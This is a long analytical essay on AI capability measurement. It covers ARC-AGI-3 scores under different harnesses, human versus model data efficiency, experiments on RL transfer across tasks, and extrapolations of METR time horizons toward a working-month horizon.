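Squaring makes a slow player look worse. A total of 7.8% could mean that a model finished every level with about 3.6 times as many moves as a person, or that it finished only a few levels and played those well. The commenter momom2 complained that the metric penalises results below the human level and gives no extra credit for results above it, which makes it close to a yes-or-no test. This is a fair criticism of how wide the gap looked at launch, but early models also failed outright. In late July, no leading model had got past the first level of one public game in the official tests.

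### From 0.5% to 100%

At launch the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% under the revised rules. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Newer models also have two very different scores. For the last three models below, the standard-harness figures come from Faisal's article and the higher figures come from ARC Prize's table. ARC Prize doesn't state the harness in that table, but its figures for the two OpenAI models and Gemini match the results reported for runs with the developers' own features, so its figure for Claude probably comes from such a run too.

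| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude leads with the standard harness and OpenAI leads with the other.

### What each harness keeps between moves

Current models reason in private text before they reply. The standard harness discards this reasoning after every move, so the model sees only a record of recent moves and the notes it included in its replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 grids. One level of a public game takes about 50 moves, so a model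 could lose the start of that level before it reached the end.

The provider harness, which uses the developer's own features, keeps the model's private reasoning and replaces older material with a summary when the conversation gets too long (compaction). When OpenAI used both features with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

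ARC Prize's September results support OpenAI's diagnosis. The foundation ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the provider harness, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and it did worse at low effort (17.5%) than with reasoning off (35.2%). With reasoning off, Astra probably did its thinking in the reply, which the harness kept. At low effort, it probably also did some thinking in private reasoning, which the harness did not keep. At high effort, it could probably work out the game again on each turn.

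The provider harness makes for a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were just thinking. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would play worse too. The standard harness also tests how well a model chooses what to write down, which is a useful skill but a different one from learning a game's rules in a few moves. ARC Prize reports both scores because it wants to compare companies on equal terms and thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness.

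A harness can also include instructions for approaching the games. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), the model has to write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% this way. So the same model, with no further training, scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 public games. The 95% score is the least reliable, because Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher effort and kept the better result, and because ARC Prize did not verify the score.

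Anyone who builds a harness can also study the public games first. ARC Prize built one with as much human knowledge as it could include and scored 95.3% on those games, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Researchers at Duke University built a harness with access to only three games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but left it at 0% on a fifth. High scores on the public games are therefore weak evidence of how well a system will do on hidden ones.

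Better memory explains part of the jump from 7.8% in July to 99.9% in September. But OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks with the standard harness alone, so the models also improved a great deal.

### Fewer moves than people

With the provider harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer moves per level.

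Before launch, ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because a model might need far more exploration than a person even in games it eventually finished. The best systems in a 2025 trial competition fitted this expectation. They tried as many moves as they could to win by chance, and the first-placed entry scored 12.6%. But ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

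Astra's replays suggest how it does this. It turned each scene into a compact shorthand of its own, noting where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make. It learned all of this in context, without any change to its weights. The result supports Amodei's view that in-context learning can replace much of the learning people do on the job, at least for jobs that last a few minutes. Sutskever's claim that models generalise far worse than people did not hold in these games, where a model needed less experience than people did, but it may still hold for learning that changes the weights.

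Counting only moves favours the model, which can think for as long as it likes between them. The human players received $5 for each game they finished in a 90-minute session, so they had much more reason to save time than moves. Some of Astra's advantage may therefore come from thinking longer before each move. The count also leaves out the model's training and the players' earlier life experience.

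### Learning new rules or practising similar games

A sceptic could accept all these scores and still doubt that models can learn something new, because the companies may have trained them on thousands of similar games.

ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two tests. A model can't memorise hidden tasks, but the public tasks show what the hidden ones look like. A company can have a model write more tasks of the same kind, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks, and any hidden task would then resemble one the model had practised. *ARC Prize 2025* calls the problem knowledge-dependent overfitting, because the model can reason but does so well only in areas its training covered thoroughly.

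The foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, which represents colours as numbers. The prompt didn't name the test or explain the numbers, but Gemini's reasoning still correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC material. ARC tasks are all over the internet, so Google may have included them without aiming to raise the score.

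Some models do very well on ARC-AGI-2 and very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the first and 2.6% on the second, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. If a high ARC-AGI-2 score reflected a general ability to work out rules, these models should do better on ARC-AGI-3's games. However, they are smaller, cheaper models, and they may lose track during a long game. Faisal also mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is tiny by current standards, so narrow training seems to be enough for a fair part of the test.

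Companies would find it harder to prepare for ARC-AGI-3 in this way, because they would have to guess the mechanics that appear only in the hidden games. But the format has been public since a 2025 preview, and current models can write thousands of simple games to train on. ARC Prize tests commercial models through an online interface, so it can't see their training data. Google and Anthropic both passed 97% within ten weeks of OpenAI's result. All three companies may have made a similar advance in general ability, or they may have started training on games once the test became famous.

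The competition entrants disclose more about their methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using an open model on a single graphics card with no internet access. The agent makes a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which it can consult after its context fills up. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but did train one version on records of the agent's own runs, so that version had practised this sort of work. Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.6% on the hidden games, according to Faisal, and nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

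The result would still be meaningful if Astra had practised on similar games. People who have played a hundred video games also pick up the next one faster. If Astra practised on many games and then finished hidden ones in half the moves people needed, it must have learned something that applies to games in general. Chollet would call this broad generalisation, but not extreme generalisation.

The amount of practice matters more for forecasts. If a model needed 10,000 practice games to become this good at new games, it may need similar practice in the next field, and its skill would then come mostly from broad training. If it needed hardly any, it should soon learn other unfamiliar tasks as quickly. An AI company could find out by training a model without any games and giving it the same test. Outsiders could instead write very different games, such as ones with chance events and opponents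 who adapt, and test existing models before anyone has had time to train on those games. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can invent new ideas, which is a different question.

### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it does not claim AGI now. It points out that the games have a narrow format, have a definite end and are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can therefore establish a rule with one or two experiments. A shopkeeper who lowers a price and sells more that week learns much less from one trial, because the weather or a rival's stock may have caused the increase.

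The games also require very little visual perception, since the model receives each grid as text. An agent that controls a robot has to get much of its information from pictures.

ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about robustness to distribution shift, because it has no familiar cases from which to measure a drop in performance. It provides much stronger evidence about sample efficiency. If the count starts with the first move, GPT-6 Astra reached human-level sample efficiency on short, deterministic puzzle games in September 2026. A forecaster who had chosen this test in March as the definition of "solved" would already have an answer. The result also covers a simple version of Patel's measure of how fast a system masters a new video game. Erdil's prediction that AI will be able to beat any game on Steam during 2027 sets a harder test in most respects, since commercial games can last dozens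 of hours and often need quick reactions and good vision, but an easier one in that Erdil set no limit on practice.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure continual learning. A model can keep notes within a game, but the official score does not count improvement from one game to the next. One entry on the community leaderboard carried changes to its weights across games, and its developer reported 63.1% on the public set. ARC Prize could use the test to measure continual learning by having a system play all 55 games in a row, checking whether the later games took fewer moves than they would have at the start, and then replaying the first game to see what the system had forgotten.

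## Does training on some tasks carry over to others?

GPT-6 Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's games in fewer moves than people needed, but outsiders don't know how much training it had beforehand. If training on some kinds of task makes a model better at others (transfer), a company can cover most work by training on part of it. If there is little transfer, the company has to buy or build data skill by skill.

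### Trillions of tokens against 200 million words

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) compares how much data people and models learn from. He estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls this "close to a million fold difference".

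Dividing the figures gives a wide range:

- 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as much as 200 million.
- 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much.
- 200 trillion is a million times as much.

So the million-fold figure is right only for a training set of about 200 trillion tokens. Alibaba's open model Qwen 3 trained on 36 trillion, 180,000 times as much as a person gets. Patel also counts each word as one token, but an English word averages about 1.3 tokens, and correcting this lowers all the ratios by about a quarter. Even at 50,000 to 1, a person would need 900,000 years to take in as much language as a model does.

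A model learns more from its text than any adult knows. Companies want it to handle law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and some of the extra data is needed for that breadth. The ratio of a model's data to a person's compares their total exposure, not how much data each needs to reach the same skill.

### What people already know

Critics of the comparison object that a model starts untrained, whereas evolution has shaped a child's brain and the child spends years seeing, hearing and touching things before anyone teaches it algebra.

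Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 that people could finish a simple platform game quickly largely because of what they knew before they started. When they altered the game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders, spikes and keys, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A similar change to a smaller game of the same kind hardly affected a learning program, because the program had never used knowledge of what the objects were.

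Patel doubts that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, while the largest models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals to learn from. His argument rules out a genome that stores a whole trained network, but not one that encodes a few compact assumptions, such as that objects persist, which could greatly reduce the data a learner needs.

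Counting what a child sees changes the comparison even more. The eyes send the brain very roughly 12 million bits a second, which comes to about 300 terabytes over the first 12 years of life. A training set of 40 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes. By this measure, the child gets about four times as much data as the model.

However, Patel and Byrnes both note that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes thinks sight supplies more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain. Without sight, the child would have about 3 terabytes, or a twenty-seventh of the model's text. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words, but this is doubtful because fluent signers receive language about as fast as listeners do. Depending on what one counts, a child gets anything from four times as much data as a model to a millionth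 as much, so the ratio alone can't support a precise forecast.

The comparison also changes if we treat pretraining as the equivalent of a human childhood. A trained model can often learn a new notation from one example in the prompt, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once.

### Whether a bigger model would need less data

The brain may also learn from less data because it is bigger. It has around 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, or weights. Larger networks do need less data to reach the same error. Patel estimates how much less from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. For a model with N parameters that has trained on D tokens, the loss is

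L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where α is about 0.34, β is about 0.28, and E, A and B are constants.

Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. When a developer has split computing power between N and D in the best way, the middle term is β/α, or about 0.82, times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term. It could reach the same loss with a last term 1.82 times as large, which means it would need less data by a factor of

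1.82^(1/β) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size can't explain a gap of thousands or millions.

The saving could be larger for the models that companies sell. These are trained on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as the formula recommends, because small models are cheaper to run, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For a model like that, the same calculation gives a factor of about 200, which is still far below 50,000, so Patel's conclusion holds. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, and it may not apply to a network as large as the brain.

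### The cost of each new skill

Patel argues that if pretraining is like a childhood that brings a model to the level of an educated adult, the model should then learn new skills easily, and he says it doesn't. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies, he says, hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add. Data firms advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or to write realistic securities filings. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

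This is better evidence than the ratio of words to tokens, because it compares learners that have both had earlier preparation. But it only shows what companies spend, which can be more than a model needs, because a company that hopes to sell a skill to millions of customers will buy more data for a small gain in reliability. Patel also doesn't measure how well the model could have done with a few good examples in its prompt.

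Byrnes makes a related argument about driving. If preparation explained the whole gap, a company could let a general learning program explore virtual worlds and watch videos for the equivalent of 18 years, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. That would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so he infers that no such program exists. One reply is that a network able to do this would be too big to run in a car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the driving network to about 32 billion parameters even in a compact format. This explains why the cars need so much data, but nobody has shown that a larger network would learn to drive in 30 hours.

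### Better data or better design

If models learn inefficiently, their progress may have come mostly from better data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested this for pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, contained pages from across the web that a trained classifier had picked as the most useful.

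Researchers trained small models from scratch on combinations of training recipes and data from different years, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest computing budget, the 2025 data cut the computing needed to reach the 2019 score by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. By this measure, data contributed about three times as much as the recipe.

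Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding them together explains 88% of the differences in score. Their estimates of computing savings fit this less well. Independent gains of 12 times and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44 times, but when they changed both recipe and data, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or only 15 times over six years.

They also warn that the balance may differ in large models. Many design changes mattered because they let companies train much bigger networks without training breaking down, and small experiments miss that benefit. Careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which has room for mediocre text as well as good text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that a few design changes with larger effects at scale may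 account for much of the measured gain.

Training on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, gave much worse results than training on the smaller Reddit-based collection. Patel and Han suggest that little of this specialised material helped with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. However, they had to extrapolate the Pile's figure, and they expect the Pile to overtake the Reddit-based collection in larger models.

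The study supports what Patel said in November about better filtering, but he and Han did not test what he said about synthetic text. The study also stops before 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on a held-out set of its own code began to fall that year about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025.

Researchers who study distribution shift already had reason to doubt that specialised training methods would help much. They had proposed many methods for making a classifier rely on features that hold in every setting, including the one that Arjovsky and colleagues tried on coloured digits. In 2020 two of those colleagues, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, compared such methods on seven collections of images, tuning each method carefully. Ordinary training did about as well as the best of them. In 2021 Koh, Sagawa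 and colleagues tested several methods on ten datasets with real shifts, such as a change of wildlife camera or hospital, and none consistently beat ordinary training.

### Ord's calculation

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning. Toby Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025) that it gives a model very little information relative to the computing power used.

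Ord starts with pretraining, where the model is given the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits of information. Once the model can predict much of the text, each token provides only about 3 bits of new information. As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by the about 10^13 tokens it trained on, and also gets 3 bits per token.

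With verifiable rewards, the model writes a long answer and then learns only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50%. When p is 2%, close to the lowest success rate that builders of training tasks accept, it is 0.14 bits.

Ord estimates that a reasoning model of early 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per problem, so it gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. He guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour or two would need a million tokens, which gives less than 0.000001 bits per token. Pretraining gives 3 bits per token, which is about 30,000 times the first figure and 3 million times the second. Ord also allows for shorter problems, and summarises the difference as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

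Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes models very good at what they practise but does little to improve them at anything else. DeepMind hoped that a program that had learned one Atari game would learn the next one faster, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. In pretraining, by contrast, models read about fashion and the Ming dynasty whether or not their developers cared about those subjects. Ord expects newer models to surprise their makers with unplanned abilities less often.

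His figures are upper limits, as he says, and a company can raise them by rewarding partial success. His inference that a model given little information will learn only narrow skills is weaker. Suppose a model already knows how to check its work but does so in only one answer out of ten. Teaching it to check every time takes very few bits, and the habit would help with almost any task. The number of bits limits how much new knowledge the rewards can add, but not how many tasks benefit.

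Reinforcement learning has added a lot to models' capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had similar losses after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, with reinforcement learning accounting for much of the difference. Loss works as a control here because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

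Ivanov found something similar across open reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). These results show that Ord's tiny numbers are compatible with large gains, but the gains may not be broad, since companies train heavily on the mathematics and programming that such indexes include.

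### Experiments on untrained tasks

Researchers can test for carry-over directly by training a model on one kind of task and measuring its performance on others. Outside researchers can't do this with commercial models, so they use small open ones.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found little evidence of carry-over. They trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, another on programming and a third on other subjects, using 40,000 questions for each. They then compared each copy with the original model on 16 tests covering mathematics, programming, and other subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The mathematics copy improved by 3.1 percentage points on mathematics and got 1.8 points worse on everything else. No copy showed a statistically significant average improvement across the two categories it wasn't trained on.

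Mathematics training improved performance on programming but reduced it on the knowledge-based questions, a difference that the average does not show. The outcome also depended on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the model gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 points on other tasks.

They also examined 18 models that other groups had published. On average these had gained 2.9 points in their training fields and lost 3.2 outside them, but results varied widely. One training method lowered scores outside the training field by 23 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and raised them by 24 in one with 14 billion. Some scores were implausibly low. On yes-no-maybe medical questions, a finance model scored 1% and the model it was built from scored 3%. Guessing would do far better, so the tests probably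 measured partly whether a model put its answer in the expected format.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found weak positive transfer on tasks that take many steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in one of five simulated environments and tested it in the other four.

| Training environment | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
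|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (making items in a Minecraft-like game) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environments it trained on and 3.4 points in others, so about 8% of the improvement carried over. More carried over between similar environments. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 29 to 47, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI lowered it from 29 to 10. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the model had come to rely on that list.

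Transfer was much stronger within an environment. A model trained only on easy WebShop tasks improved from 17 to 78 on the hard ones. Forgetting was also mild. After a WebShop model trained in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, though training in five environments in a row caused more forgetting of ALFWorld and SearchQA. This is encouraging for continual learning, but the model still needed a full round of training for each environment, rather than a few days on a job.

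The clearest positive result is in *REASONING GYM* (2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one category of puzzle at a time. Training on games improved its results by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a category called cognition, even though it remained poor at the games. The researchers think it learned to work within constraints. Some of the improvement may again come from formatting, since the model was rewarded partly for formatting and its rewards jumped early in training as it learned the format.

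Training on varied tasks seems to help models on other tasks. *RLVE* (2025) trained a strong 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in 400 environments that adjusted their difficulty to the model's ability. Its average score on six reasoning tests rose by 3.4 points, compared with 0.5 points from continuing its original reinforcement learning, which used more than three times as much computing. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) fixed the training set at 20,000 programming problems and found that a model did better on mathematics when the problems came from four kinds of exercise than when they all came from one.

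*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that transfer depends heavily on how much information the agent has to take in at each step in the training environment and how much planning the tasks there require.

Researchers disagree about how far mathematics training carries over to other tasks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares four fields by the performance theory can guarantee, rather than by raw test scores. Mathematics training improved the guarantee in all three other fields, including general reasoning, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it lowered performance on their knowledge-based questions. Both studies found that mathematics training carried over better than programming training.

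Training on tasks that a program can check seems to help less with work that a program can't check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) held the number of training prompts fixed and varied their subject and the kind of reward. Verifiable rewards improved reasoning, but their gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below those from a reward model, which scores answers by predicting what people would prefer. Training on open-ended conversation with a reward model also brought large gains in reasoning and programming. So transfer was stronger from conversation to reasoning, the direction that companies have used less to build reasoning models.

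The controlled experiments used only small models, and larger ones may transfer more. Hu and colleagues looked for this in families of published models, but found that gains in the training field grew faster with model size than gains outside it. However, their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and their results varied so widely that the trend is uncertain.

### The transfer each forecast needs

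Amodei expects that broad training may be enough. That requires gains on untrained tasks to keep growing as companies add environments. The experiments on variety point in that direction, but the effects are small. If each new environment added the 3.4 points that Xi and colleagues found, about 17 environments would raise a model's score on an unfamiliar task from 30% to 90%. In *RLVE*, 400 environments together added about 3.4 points. The comparison is rough because the models and tests were different, but gains from separate environments clearly don't simply add together. For Amodei to be right, large models would have to combine these gains much better than small ones do.

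Patel's forecast of AI-run research requires less transfer from the models. An AI that does research has to carry skills from easy experiments to hard ones and between mathematics and programming, and small models already do both fairly well. It also has to choose good questions, which nobody can score quickly, and the conversation results are discouraging for skills of that kind. The forecast also assumes that the learning methods AI discovers will work in many fields. None of these experiments tests that assumption, because each one changes the tasks and keeps the learning method fixed.

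Reed's forecast of slow progress through one industry after another depends on strong transfer within a field and weak transfer between fields. The 41-point and 3.4-point results fit it well, at least for a 7-billion-parameter model. They also fit the view that the order in which models learn tasks will depend on cost, except that once a company had paid to train a model for one job, similar jobs would cost less.

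Sutskever's claim that people generalise far better than models is right only if the gap remains when companies train large models on very varied tasks. Weak transfer in small models is consistent with his claim, but none of these experiments gave people the same training. In a 2017 review, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found little evidence that chess, music or memory training improves people's unrelated abilities. If people who practised online shopping also improved by only a few points at household tasks in a text game, the models' 3.4-point gain would not be evidence that they generalise worse. People's advantage would then be that they need little practice to learn each new skill, as Patel's comparison with the hundred professors suggests.

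## Forecasting from trends, computing power and scaling laws

Experiments on transfer measure how far skills carry over in today's models, but they don't predict when the generalisation problem will be solved. To estimate a date, forecasters often plot a measure of progress against time or computing power and extend the line. The most cited example is METR's plot of the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

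### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the easiest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a program to do it, takes about an hour. The longest take many hours.

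Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then tried every task about eight times, with automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t))).

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6 for these tasks, so the odds of success fall by about 45% each time the length doubles. A model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at 35% of 54-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 5.4 hours. This roughly fivefold difference between the 50% and 80% horizons agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons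 are four to six times shorter.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chance of success also varies among tasks near the horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

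*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, across 26 AI systems, one system's repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. So a model near its horizon can do some kinds of task reliably but cannot do others of the same length. The horizon will rise if models generalise better or if developers train them on more kinds of task, and the measure doesn't separate these two causes.

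### Extending the line to a working month

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

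A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get there is

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6,

and 2.6 doublings at 3.6 months each take about nine and a half months, which gives early September 2027. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, although they noted that the faster trend of 2024–2025 would bring the date forward to about 2027.

The date moves if one of the inputs changes:

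| Change to the calculation | Date for one working month |
|---|---|
| None | September 2027 |
| Today's true horizon is half as long | December 2027 |
| The model must succeed 80% of the time | May 2028 |
| Doubling slows to every seven months | June 2028 |
| The month is measured by people who already know the project | May to December 2028 |

The last row uses a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the software's maintainers did. METR's task lengths come mostly from contractors, so a task of 167 hours on its scale may take an experienced employee much less than a month.

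METR has had few long tasks to measure with. In a January note on an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) said it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In a March note, METR (2026) called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty.

In January 2026, Cotra extended the trend and predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this far too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. Doubling every 3.6 months from that model's release would have given about 75 hours by 20 November, but METR's figure was 27, close to her original prediction. The new tasks may give lower estimates than the old ones, in which case changing the tasks alone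 can change the horizon by a factor of two or three.

Errors like this have fairly little effect on the forecast date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the older data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months.

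For more distant dates, the shape of the curve matters much more. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would reach 167 hours only about three weeks earlier. But the doubling times would add up to

3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months,

so the horizon would become infinite in three years. With a constant doubling time, it would reach about 14 working years by then. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried four curve shapes and found that they fit the older data equally well. For a horizon of 125 years, steady exponential growth gave a range from June 2031 to October 2033, and one accelerating curve gave July 2028 to March 2032.

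Human time may also become a worse guide to difficulty as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the relation seen so far will hold for tasks longer than the current ones.

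Other forecasters extrapolate the speed of research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimates for Anthropic and concluded that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which their group wrote. They all now expect that in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their forecast depends even more on the trend continuing, because it assumes that faster research will keep making research faster.

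### Other fields and untidier work

The dates above apply to self-contained software tasks with clear instructions. METR's 2025 comparison of fields estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind.

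Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, the 2.6 doublings that take nine and a half months in software would take more than four years.

A short horizon may be due to one weak skill. OSWorld, a paper introducing a test of computer use, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If one such skill holds back a whole field, fixing it could produce a sudden improvement that the earlier trend would not have predicted.

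The measure doesn't work at all for some tasks. Models answer questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so a video's length barely predicts its difficulty. On a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did no worse on the expensive jobs than on the cheap ones. METR also noted that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

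Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and train on them. A fourth measure, which tests models without outside tools, showed no similar acceleration, though only about a year of its data predates reasoning models.

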